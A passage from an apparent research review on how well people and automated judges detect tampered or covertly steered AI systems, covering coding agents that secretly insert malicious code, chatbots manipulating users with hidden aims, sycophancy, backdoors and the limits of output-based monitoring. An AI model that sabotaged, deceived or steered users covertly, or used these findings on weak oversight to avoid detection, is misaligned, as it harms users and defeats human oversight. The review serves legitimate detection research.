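| Suggested grade too low | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Suggested grade too high | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Goulas and colleagues emphasise the first row. After they allowed for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.3 points, or 22%. The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. Teachers left about half of the error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it, so most of the failure to correct the grade had nothing to do with AI.

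These are averages, so they don't show how many teachers left the grade untouched and how many moved it partway. Some teachers may have had reasons to depart from the arithmetic, such as giving credit for effort. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with fair grades one point higher or lower, but this tests the effect of the label, not the size of the remaining error. A teacher who ignored the list of correct answers would have failed by not looking at information that was on the screen.

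The explanation for the label's effect is less convincing. Goulas and colleagues say that teachers let harsh AI grades stand because they thought the AI system was more competent. Yet they report that teachers rated the AI system's ability lower than a colleague's, for harsh grades as well as generous ones. The teachers gave these ratings after grading the exercise, so they may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had just done.

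Li and colleagues report an "awareness-action gap", but they did not measure how many of the people who noticed a fault (8.6%) went on to use the faulty result. Their evidence is that participants rated the fault in the medical task as very severe, averaging 4.33 out of 5, although they had noticed it in only 7.3% of cases. The sample questionnaire reveals the tampering just before asking how severe it is, so these ratings show that people recognise a danger once someone has pointed it out.

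Another problem is that the questionnaire has a separate form for each task, and the form ends by disclosing the tampering. If participants filled in each form right after the task, they knew about the tampering before they began their second task. The overall rates would then come partly from people who had received a specific warning, which would make the rates even more discouraging.

Some studies record only people's final decisions. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people assess candidates for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI systems that favoured some racial groups. The University of Washington (2025) reports that participants' choices showed little bias when they worked without recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them about 90% of the time.

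The comparison with unaided choices shows what the recommendations changed, but not whether people missed the bias or noticed it and went along with it. The bias would have been hard to notice, since it would emerge only across many recommendations and each one could look reasonable by itself.

Medical studies have the same ambiguity. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when an AI system made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Even doctors trained in how AI systems work followed wrong advice. Sánchez considers this evidence limited because it comes from single studies or from designs with important weaknesses. A doctor who gives the wrong diagnosis after seeing a wrong suggestion may not have examined the image closely, may have seen nothing odd in it, or may have doubted the suggestion but deferred to it.

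The same review describes a Swedish trial in which AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, while the reading workload fell by 44%. Following a system's suggestions can be a good habit when they are usually right. In experiments that show people only faulty output, trusting it is always a mistake, so these experiments cannot measure what people would lose by trusting a usually reliable system less.

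### What the designs have in common

The table lists the main results. The percentages in the fourth column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the participants by skill.

| Study | What participants knew | What counted as success | Faulty items | Sound items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coding With "Enemy"*, no monitor | Nothing about sabotage | Malicious code kept out | 6% | None |
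| *Coding With "Enemy"*, correct warning | A warning on the screen | Malicious code kept out | 44% | None |
| Li and colleagues, one-time notice | A general notice about safety | Noticing anything unusual | 8.6% | None |
| Li and colleagues, one-time notice | A general notice about safety | Describing the fault correctly | 2.7% | None |
| Beck and colleagues | Values might be wrong | Flagging a wrong value | about 67% | about 67% accepted |
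| Goulas and colleagues | Which answers were correct | Moving the grade toward the fair one | 36–54% of the error removed | None |

The highest figure comes from the study that told people where to look. Beck and colleagues' workers checked one value at a time, with the table it came from on the same screen. The developers had five hours' worth of code and no indication that any particular part deserved attention. The gap between 67% and 6% is therefore mostly due to the difference in tasks, although the faults and the participants also differed.

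Only Beck and colleagues included items without faults. Li and colleagues did not, so the rise from 8.6% to 25% with their interrupting alert may mean that people examined the output more closely, or that the alert made them more willing to answer "Unsure" about anything.

A study could measure the three steps separately with little extra work. In the coding experiment, for example, software could record whether a developer opened the relevant file and for how long. A neutral question at the end, asked before any disclosure, would show whether the developer had noticed anything, and the finished project would show whether they had acted. Half of the sessions should use an agent with no hidden aim. Each participant should take part only once, because they would no longer be unsuspecting in a second session.

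### Whether people take more care at work

Participants in these studies had little to lose. Beck and colleagues paid participants £1.95 for the task, and Goulas and colleagues thanked teachers with a €0.50 donation to charity. The online shop experiment exposed no real person's data. People who could lose a client or harm a patient might check more carefully, so these experiments may underestimate how reliably they detect faults.

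Beck and colleagues tested a small version of this objection by promising half of their workers a chance at a bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference. But the bonus was £0.75 for the most accurate tenth, worth about 7 or 8 pence to an average worker, and a much weaker incentive than a professional reputation. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small, and also that people were already doing their best. Some workers had written to say that they found the task interesting.

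Higher stakes give people a reason to open the file and to reject code they doubt, so they would probably affect those steps more than steps that depend on knowledge. A worker who misunderstands the rules for counting emissions could take great care and still accept the wrong value. A worried reviewer could ask someone who knows the rules, but the experiment didn't offer that option.

Evidence from clinical records supports the objection to some extent. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is far better than any result in the experiments on unsuspecting users. But reviewers have good reason to expect errors that common, and a clinician who was present at a consultation can compare the note with what they remember. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially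 hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A compromised assistant that left out a side effect would produce a fault of that kind.

People can also be less careful at work than in a study. Study participants know that researchers will look at what they do, and they spend only hours with an unfamiliar system, while an employee may have used the same assistant for months without a serious problem. One teacher in Li and colleagues' study said they had once thought AI output needed double or triple checking, but that this assistant was "just fine". If a single session can have that effect, months of sound answers may have a stronger one. The developer who always clicked "approve" had presumably formed the habit before the experiment began.

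Professionals with a lot at stake sometimes miss faults in their own work. Fortune (2026) describes how this happened to Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University professor who leads a team that develops AI for healthcare. Topaz routinely used AI tools to polish papers, and one of the tools inserted a fabricated reference. Topaz had a reputation to protect and knew that such tools invent references, but missed it and submitted the paper to a journal, which asked about the reference a few weeks later. This was ordinary error, not tampering, and we can't tell from a single case how often it happens.

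## What users' ratings and reports reveal about steered or altered models

Developers use feedback from ordinary users to judge whether a change to a model has gone well. This feedback includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, online complaints, recommendations to friends and decisions to stop using the service. In several experiments, it barely changed when someone steered a model against its users, and in some the steered model got better ratings.

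### Good ratings for misleading assistants

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 participants, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Participants then rated the chatbot.

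| | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave new information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative, not adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Biased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |

An automated fact-check rated 26.5% of the chatbot's claims supporting the theories as clearly false, compared with 11.8% of its claims opposing them. The participants' ratings of bias did not reflect this difference.

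The chatbot was instructed to persuade in both groups, and no group talked to a neutral assistant, so participants may have been right to find both versions slightly biased. Participants had also chosen theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that argued against a theory was contradicting them. Costello and colleagues think this may explain why that version seemed more adversarial. Still, a developer who used these ratings to choose between the two versions would have picked the one that told more falsehoods.

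The misled participants gave up the false claims after the researchers told them what had happened and had a second chatbot correct the errors. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with advertising in *GenAI Advertising*. They built a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers, and 179 people used it with no advertisements, with unlabelled ones or with ones labelled "Sponsored". Participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than without any, partly because some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. This is not a general rule, because the groups had only about 30 people each and the advertisements may have made the older GPT-3.5's answers worse.

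Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One assumed that the chatbot had mentioned certain companies "simply because they are popular". Meier and colleagues expect readers to find similarly innocent explanations for misspellings. About half of the participants shown the "Sponsored" label did not notice it.

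### Being influenced and noticing it

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much promotion by an AI system influenced 2,012 regular e-book readers and whether they noticed it. Each participant chose a book to receive after the study from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the books were marked for promotion. The researchers then asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured.

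| What the assistant did | Chose a promoted book | Reported any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Listed promoted books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | about 10% |
| Tried to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Tried to persuade while hiding its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% |

The 10% is calculated from two other figures in the paper. It can serve as a rough false alarm rate because people in that group who reported bias were not much better than chance at naming the promoted books. With that rate, d′ is about 0.5 for the assistant that did not try to hide its aim and about 0.25 for the one that did. Both are far below the d′ of 2.2 for Meier and colleagues' panel, which knew what to look for.

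Compared with the first row, the concealing assistant changed the choices of about 14 people in 100 and produced about 5 extra reports of bias. The other persuading assistant changed the choices of about 34 and produced about 13 extra reports. The ratio of extra reports to changed choices is nearly the same for both, which suggests that concealment reduced reports largely by making the assistant less persuasive. But the ratio for the concealing assistant is very uncertain, because its true number of extra reports could be anywhere from about 0 to 10.

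Warning people about the promotion did not protect them much either. Salvi and colleagues told another group that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books as sponsored. In this group, 55.5% chose a promoted book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without a warning.

Participants' satisfaction with their books did not reveal the steering either. Everyone could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted and offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by about 1 point among people who had used an ordinary search page.

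Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured noticing less directly. They had 233 people discuss invented dilemmas with an assistant, some about purchases and some about personal conflicts. One version of the assistant served the participant, a second secretly tried to steer them toward a harmful option, and a third did the same with the help of established psychological tactics. These are the results for purchases:

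| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Called the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned ulterior motives without being asked | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row.)

Sabour and colleagues call the helpfulness ratings comparable, but with about 40 people in each group, a fall from 97.5% to 78.9% is unlikely to be chance. The ratings did reflect the steering, but a developer could see this only by comparing the steered assistant with a neutral one, because 79% looks like a good score by itself. In the personal dilemmas, steering more than tripled the share of harmful switches, from 12.8% to about 42%, while fewer than 10% of participants mentioned ulterior motives. More people may have had suspicions that they did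 not volunteer.

In these two experiments, far more people followed the assistant than voiced suspicion. A longer experiment found the reverse. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After a month of normal use, the chatbot began arguing covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after a single openly persuasive conversation.

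On average, participants noticed something different about the modified chatbot. On a five-point scale, they scored it 0.13 points higher than users of the unmodified chatbot did for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. All four differences were barely statistically significant. Participants trusted the modified chatbot no less, and the number of messages they sent did not differ reliably.

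The topic may explain the contrast with the book experiment. People expect a shopping assistant to recommend books, but a political argument in a chat about household budgets might seem out of place. Velez and colleagues' participants also had eight weeks to form an impression, and had been told in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material.

A gap measured in standard deviations can serve as a d′ if each rating represents a user's level of suspicion. For the question about persuasion, the gap was 0.13 for the covert arguments and 1.55 for the open conversation. At 0.13, one user's rating provides almost no evidence. Comparing about 960 users of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap, but normally only the company running a chatbot can make that comparison, and Velez and colleagues worry about cases where that company is doing the steering.

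The average also doesn't show how many people noticed. Only 60% of the participants in the covert group had a conversation that touched on basic income. If those participants account for the whole difference, their average rise was about 0.22 points. That could mean one in nine of them became clearly suspicious and moved up two points, or one in five moved up one.

### A harmless alteration and 20 million responses

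Google has run a much larger test of whether altering a model changes its ratings. It added SynthID-Text, a watermark that lets someone with a secret key check whether a text probably came from Google's models. A language model normally picks each token partly at random. The watermark replaces the random numbers with numbers computed from the key and the preceding few tokens, which leaves a statistical pattern in the choice of words.

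*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google sent a random share of requests to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, differences that could easily be chance. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

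Dathathri and colleagues conclude that the watermark made a negligible difference to quality, and their results support this well. But the ratings don't measure whether readers could tell the versions apart. A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer, and a reader who recognised the watermark but didn't mind it would rate both versions alike. If some readers preferred the watermarked wording and equally many disliked it, their ratings would cancel out.

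A few perceptive readers would also have too little effect on such a large average to be detected. Suppose 80% of ratings are normally thumbs-up, and one rater in 1,000 always recognises the watermark and gives it a thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rate would fall by 0.08 percentage points. If 1% of the responses received a rating, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.3 points. The figures would also exclude anyone who noticed something but left without rating the response.

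In *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, the blogger Goedecke describes an informal online quiz that asked readers to identify watermarked text. Each of the ten questions offered three answers from the same model, one of them watermarked. After about 4,700 responses, the average score was 3.44 out of ten, compared with the 3.33 expected from guessing.

With so many responses, even that small excess is unlikely to be luck. Goedecke attributes it to people who chose the first option every time, which earns a score of 4. They would have to make up about 16% of respondents to explain the whole excess, or about 11% if the total includes an early round in which the watermarked answer came first too often. If there were fewer of them, readers may have had a very slight ability to tell which answer was watermarked, getting about one extra question right per hundred.

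The spread of scores is better evidence of whether a few individuals could tell. Among 73 people who took the quiz just after Goedecke reshuffled the answers, one scored seven and nobody scored higher. If everyone had guessed, one or two people would be expected to score seven or above. The group is small, but its scores show no sign that a few people could tell.

The best reason to think readers cannot see this watermark is its design. In the configuration that Google tested on Gemini, a response is exactly as likely with the watermark as without it, averaged over all possible keys. A reader who sees one response and does not have the key therefore cannot tell from the text whether it is watermarked. The guarantee is weaker across many responses, because the watermark somewhat reduces the variety among them.

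Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models would use a version of the same method and said readers would not be able to tell the difference. It cites the Gemini ratings and the side-by-side study, but better support for that claim comes from its explanation of how the watermark replaces one source of randomness with another. No similar argument applies to a steered model, because steering is meant to change what the model writes.

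### Three companies' accounts of altered models

In 2025, three companies published accounts of changes to their models that went wrong. Only the Grok case involved tampering. The other two involved a developer's own update and a set of technical faults, but they still show how users' ratings and reports change when a model's behaviour changes.

| Case | What users could see | Who noticed | How soon | What aggregate figures showed |
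|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April | Flattery and too much agreement | Some expert testers, then OpenAI's monitoring, which included user feedback | Before launch, then three days after the rollout began | Test users liked the update, and most evaluations looked good |
| Claude, requests sent to the wrong servers, August | Worse answers, repeatedly for some people | Users | Complaints began in early August, and a fix came after 30 days | Evaluations missed the problem |
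| Claude, corrupted text, August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Anthropic, during a period of rising complaints | Eight days to remove the cause | Evaluations missed the problem |
| Grok's changed instructions, May | Claims about "white genocide" in replies on other subjects | Users of the social network X | The same day | Played no evident part |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the GPT-4o update. Before launch, a small number of users tried the new version, and their ratings and usage compared well with those for the old one. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI went with the users' ratings, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

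The ratings were not a fully independent check, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards it used in training the update. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval. OpenAI believes the added data probably strengthened the sycophancy. Sycophancy is also hard to recognise from a single conversation, because an answer that agrees with the user may be right.

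It is less clear what changed after launch. OpenAI states only that it watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. The number of users may explain the change. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, so even if very few recognised the problem, OpenAI would have received many detailed complaints describing what was wrong, which a thumbs-down cannot do.

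According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not distinguish early user reports of the first of three faults from normal variation in feedback. The fault sent requests to the wrong servers and initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August an unrelated change caused more requests to be misrouted, and at the worst hour two days later the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

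A hypothetical example shows why the first stage was so hard to see. If users complained about 1 in 1,000 normal answers and 1 in 100 faulty ones, complaints would rise by only 7% when 0.8% of answers were faulty, and a busy week could also cause that increase. Complaints would more than double when 16% of answers were faulty.

Some users had much better evidence of a fault than the average suggests. After one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some users could get repeated poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic describes the resulting reports as confusing and contradictory. Its evaluations did not help, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident,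 lists it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

Users could notice the change to Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, without statistical analysis. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked Grok about a player's statistics during the few hours when the chatbot kept bringing up "white genocide". According to xAI's statement, someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that the change had bypassed the company's review process.

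Grok replied publicly on X, so thousands of people could compare its answers, which were plainly off topic. Neither condition holds when an assistant slants its answer to a user's question in a private conversation. The Grok incident was not isolated. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company removed a directive from Grok's instructions in July after another outburst.

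Reports of this kind cannot provide a detection rate. An alteration is recorded only if someone notices it or the company discloses it, so the record would look the same whether users catch nearly all alterations or one in a hundred. The record also makes alterations seem more obvious than they usually are, because obvious ones are more likely to become known.

Velez and colleagues' experiment suggests what users' reports may miss. If a company had run the same covert campaign on its own customers, it would have seen no clear change in trust or use. The customers would have had no comparison group, and four in ten would never have encountered the argument, so the campaign might have left no public trace.

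### When the outputs themselves are not enough

More careful readers would catch some of what users miss, but there is a limit to what anyone can learn from outputs. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) explored this limit with automated judges in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*. They ran a clean AI system and six tampered versions of it, each with one altered component, such as the instructions or the model itself. A set of fixed rules and two language models then judged 7,560 outputs.

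| Judge | Clean outputs accepted | Tampered outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model | 99.7% | 94.1% |

In Su and colleagues' study, GPT-5-nano accepted more tampered outputs than the fixed rules did, but it also rejected far fewer clean ones. It rejected tampered outputs about 20 times as often as clean ones, compared with about 5 times for the fixed rules, so its rejections were stronger evidence of tampering. The figure of 20 is rough because GPT-5-nano rejected only about three clean outputs. Su and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are worse at detecting tampering, but the judges were assessing whether outputs were good, so many of the tampered outputs they accepted may have been sound answers.

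When Su and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering instead, it flagged 54.0% of clean outputs, 52.6% of outputs from the system with altered instructions, and 51.2% of those from a system with altered supporting software. Its d′ was about zero for both altered systems, meaning it could not distinguish their outputs from clean ones. Larger and newer models might do better where the tampering leaves some trace.

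Where it leaves none, no judge can. Su and colleagues prove a general limit, which in the terms used here is:

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ N × ε

N is the number of answers the judge reads, and ε measures how much the tampering changes the system's answers, averaged over the requests it receives. If tampering changes one answer in 1,000, the detection rate of someone who reads 20 answers can exceed their false alarm rate by at most 2 percentage points. If ε is zero, reading more answers does not help. The proof applies to any judge, whether a person or a program.

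A system can make the same decisions as a clean one on ordinary requests and still be unsafe. In one test, a system with a backdoor matched the clean system's decisions on every ordinary task, but when a request contained the trigger, 81% of its answers were harmful.

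## Whether detection differs between model families

The limit that Su and colleagues proved depends on how much tampering changes a system's answers. The same kind of tampering may change one model's answers more than another's, so a detection rate for one model family, such as Llama, may not hold for another, such as Qwen. Meier and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, as their raters judged outputs from four altered models besides Llama 8B.

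### Five altered models

| Altered model | Fine-tuning | Compromised outputs caught | 95% confidence interval | Clean outputs cleared | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Full | 61% | 51–70% | 97% | 91% |
| Ministral 8B | Full | 63% | 53–72% | 97% | 86% |
| Qwen 7B | Partial | 69% | 59–77% | 99% | 91% |
| Llama 70B | Partial | 81% | 72–87% | 98% | 90% |
| Qwen 72B | Partial | 83% | 74–89% | 97% | 92% |

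The number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of weights. The confidence intervals and the tests below are calculated from the published percentages and assume 100 compromised outputs per model and independent judgements.

The panel cleared clean outputs at nearly the same rate for every model. It wrongly flagged 12 of 500, between one and three per model, and chance could easily produce differences that small. The models therefore differ almost entirely in how often the panel detected their compromised outputs. Overall accuracy understates these differences. It rises from 79% for Llama 8B to 90% for Qwen 72B, while the share of compromised outputs that the panel missed falls from 39% to 17%.

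The results don't allow a ranking of the three small models. The widest gap among them is 8 points, between Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, and its confidence interval runs from −5 to 21 points. The gap between small and large models is harder to attribute to chance. The panel caught 193 of 300 compromised outputs from the small models (64%) and 164 of 200 from the large ones (82%), a difference of 18 points with a confidence interval from 10 to 25.

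This interval applies only to these five altered models, not to small and large models in general. Each row of the table describes a single altered copy, and a second altered copy of the same model might produce more or less conspicuous text. If each copy counts as one observation, there are only five, and the two large models would take the top two places one time in ten even if size made no difference.

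The two large models offer the fairest comparison between families because they are about the same size and had the same kind of fine-tuning. Their detection rates differ by 2 points, with an interval from −9 to 13. These results give no sign of a moderate difference between the families, though one could still exist.

Meier and colleagues say that tampering was slightly easier to notice in the larger models, particularly in single judgements. They conjecture that simply using bigger models would not make tampering less noticeable.

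### What else differed

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, while partial fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The three partially tuned models have the three highest detection rates, so the ranking matches training method as closely as it matches model size.

The two Qwen models help to separate these explanations because both come from the Qwen 2.5 release and had partial fine-tuning. The panel caught 14 points more of the larger model's compromised outputs (interval 2 to 26). The gap between the two Llama models is wider, at 20 points, but they differ in training method as well as size, and the larger one comes from a later release. Size, or something that goes with it, therefore probably affects detection apart from any effect of training method, although the Qwen comparison used only one copy of each model.

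Meier and colleagues also made partially tuned versions of Llama 8B and Ministral, but they report human judgements only for the fully tuned ones. Asking raters to judge the partially tuned Llama 8B would be an easy way to find out how much the method matters.

Raters may also have used answer length as a cue, though their instructions did not mention it. As in the pairs, length does not seem to have been the main cue. Full fine-tuning shortened Ministral's answers much more than Llama 8B's, yet the detection rates were similar, at 63% and 61%. Meier and colleagues give no lengths for the other three models, so unusually short answers could still explain some of the large models' higher rates. Length can also depend on the training method. Ministral's answers averaged 70 tokens after full fine-tuning and 98 after partial fine-tuning, while Llama 8B's averaged about 146 after either.

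The paper does not report the order in which the panel judged the models, which could also have affected the results. If the panel judged the large models last, its members would already have read hundreds of outputs from the small ones and may have learned what to look for.

Raters did not consistently catch more outputs from the models whose benchmark scores fell most after tampering. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about the form of an answer, the altered Llama 8B scored 19 points below the original, Llama 70B 39 points below, Ministral 55 and Qwen 72B 65. The panel caught far fewer compromised outputs from Ministral than from Llama 70B, even though Ministral's score fell more. A model can apparently get worse at a test without its everyday answers looking odd, so measuring visible damage would require counting the signs of damage in the answers themselves.

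### What the pairs add

Raters who saw pairs did about equally well with every model, averaging 89% for the small models and 91% for the large ones. This is consistent with the gap in single judgements, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. By the formulas given earlier, d′ is about 2.2 for Llama 8B and 2.9 for Llama 70B, and that difference should raise the paired score by only about 4 points.

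The paired scores are more useful for extending the earlier comparison between the bell-curve account of suspicion and the simpler account to all five models. In the simpler account, a compromised output has either an unmistakable mark or none. Each account predicts a paired score from the single judgements.

| Altered model | Observed score in pairs | Predicted from bell curves | Predicted from a clear mark or none |
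|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 91% | 94% | 80% |
| Ministral 8B | 86% | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen 7B | 91% | 98% | 84% |
| Llama 70B | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Qwen 72B | 92% | 98% | 91% |

For the large models, the clear-mark account predicts the observed scores almost exactly, while the bell curves predict scores that are too high. For Llama 8B, the bell curves predict the scores better. Perhaps tampering left an obvious mark in about four-fifths of the large models' compromised outputs and little trace in the rest, while more of Llama 8B's compromised outputs had only faint signs. If so, detection rates differ because tampering damaged the text more visibly in some models' outputs than in others'.

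Raters may instead have made occasional careless choices that kept every paired score near 90%, whatever the outputs looked like. The earlier cautions about the small number of false alarms and the separate groups of raters also apply. The pattern justifies counting the marks in each model's outputs, but it doesn't establish that the large models' outputs contained more.

### Four coding agents

The developers in *Coding With "Enemy"* each worked with one of four agents: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiniMax-M2.7. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that sabotage succeeded in 95%, 94% and 100% of sessions with the three most capable agents, and in 82% with the least capable. It does not name the agent behind each figure or give the number of sessions per agent.

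Developers stopped the sabotage in 5 of the 88 sessions without a monitor. The researchers tested one agent under two sets of instructions, which suggests five groups of about 17 or 18 sessions. If the groups were that size, the percentages imply that developers stopped the sabotage three times with the 82% agent, once with each of two others, and never with the fourth.

On these counts, developers stopped the sabotage in 18% of sessions with the 82% agent and 3% of sessions with the other three combined. The intervals are wide (6% to 41% and 1% to 10%), and chance alone would put at least three of the developers' five successes in any one of the four groups about a quarter of the time.

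The stronger reason to believe in a real difference is the newsletter's explanation that the 82% agent sometimes revealed its aim in messages the developer could see. A developer could therefore become suspicious without opening the code, which many participants barely read. If that happened, the lower rate reflects how the agent communicated rather than how visible its malicious code was.

The difference in detection may not reflect a lasting trait of the model family either. Two of the four agents refused the researchers' explicit instructions and cooperated only after the researchers reworded the task, so the agents did not all work from the same instructions. The wording might affect how much an agent reveals.

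### Comparisons of human and machine text

Researchers have been comparing generating models for longer in studies of whether people can tell machine text from human text. That is a different task, as an earlier section explained, but its history shows how much a comparison between models can depend on factors other than the models themselves.

In *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023), university students played a game in which they read a passage one sentence at a time. A person had written the beginning, and in most passages a model took over at some point. Players tried to stop at the first machine-written sentence. They earned five points for finding it, one point fewer for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping too early.

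With short stories, players scored significantly higher when the text came from GPT-2 small than when it came from GPT-2 XL, a model of the same family about 13 times as large. This was the clearest effect of any factor in the study. In a later round, however, scores did not differ significantly between GPT-2 XL and GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. Dugan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the format, since players who see one sentence at a time have little context. They cite an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which people who judged whole texts were right at most 62% of the time with GPT-2 XL and did no better than chance with GPT-3.

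Some changes to a single model also affected detection. Players recognised GPT-2 XL's text more easily when it picked its words more randomly. Fine-tuning it on recipes made no significant difference, although the tuned model predicted unseen recipes much better. Fine-tuning need not leave signs that readers notice, so those in Meier and colleagues' outputs probably came from the particular alteration.

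In these older studies, larger models were harder to detect or size made no difference, whereas Meier and colleagues' panel caught more of the larger models' outputs. The results are compatible because the raters had different tasks. Raters in the older studies had to tell a model from a person, which is harder with larger models because they usually write more like people. Meier and colleagues' raters compared an altered model with its unaltered version, and size makes both more fluent. A misspelling might also stand out more in polished prose, though this is speculation.

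Recent studies find modest differences between generating models. Loth and colleagues averaged participants' ratings of origin for each model, with lower scores meaning that the text seemed more human. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.463, GPT-4o 0.498, and the smaller open models between 0.519 and 0.545. Loth and colleagues emphasise that the confidence intervals overlap, but the interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo ends at 0.495 and the one for Llama 2 13B begins at 0.505, so those two probably do differ. The difference is too small to help much in judging a single text, and participants found GPT-4o no harder to recognise than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

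A difference between models can also come from one rater. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five experienced users of language models judge sets of 60 articles, half of them machine-written. By majority vote, the panel recognised all 30 articles by GPT-4o, all 30 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 29 of 30 by o1-pro, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The raters' average individual detection rates were 93%, 94% and 79%, respectively.

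The lower average for o1-pro came from a single person, who recognised only 5 of the o1-pro articles, compared with 26 of the GPT-4o articles and all of the Claude ones. This rater relied too heavily on informality as a sign of human writing. Another rater recognised only 24 of the Claude articles and wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human ones in the same set. That person looked mainly for words that AI models overuse, but had never used Claude and did not know which words it overuses.

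Meier and colleagues used only three raters per task. If two of them shared a habit that worked better on some models than on others, their votes could create a gap in detection rates between models.

The way a model talks can matter more than which model it is. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then decide which was the human. In some conversations, the model had instructions to play a character with a particular style. The results in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* give these rates of correct choices:

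| Model | Without a character | With a character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 64% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 44% |

The two models were almost equally easy to identify when they weren't instructed to play a character, but 17 points apart when they were. Adding the character changed GPT-4.5's result by 37 points. A researcher who tested both models under only one set of instructions could conclude that the choice of model matters very little or a great deal, depending on which instructions they used.

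### Separating the explanations

A gap in detection rates between two models could have at least three causes. The families may differ in some lasting way, such as their usual style. Tampering may have damaged one model's text more visibly than the other's. Or one model's replies may have raised or lowered the rater's suspicion.

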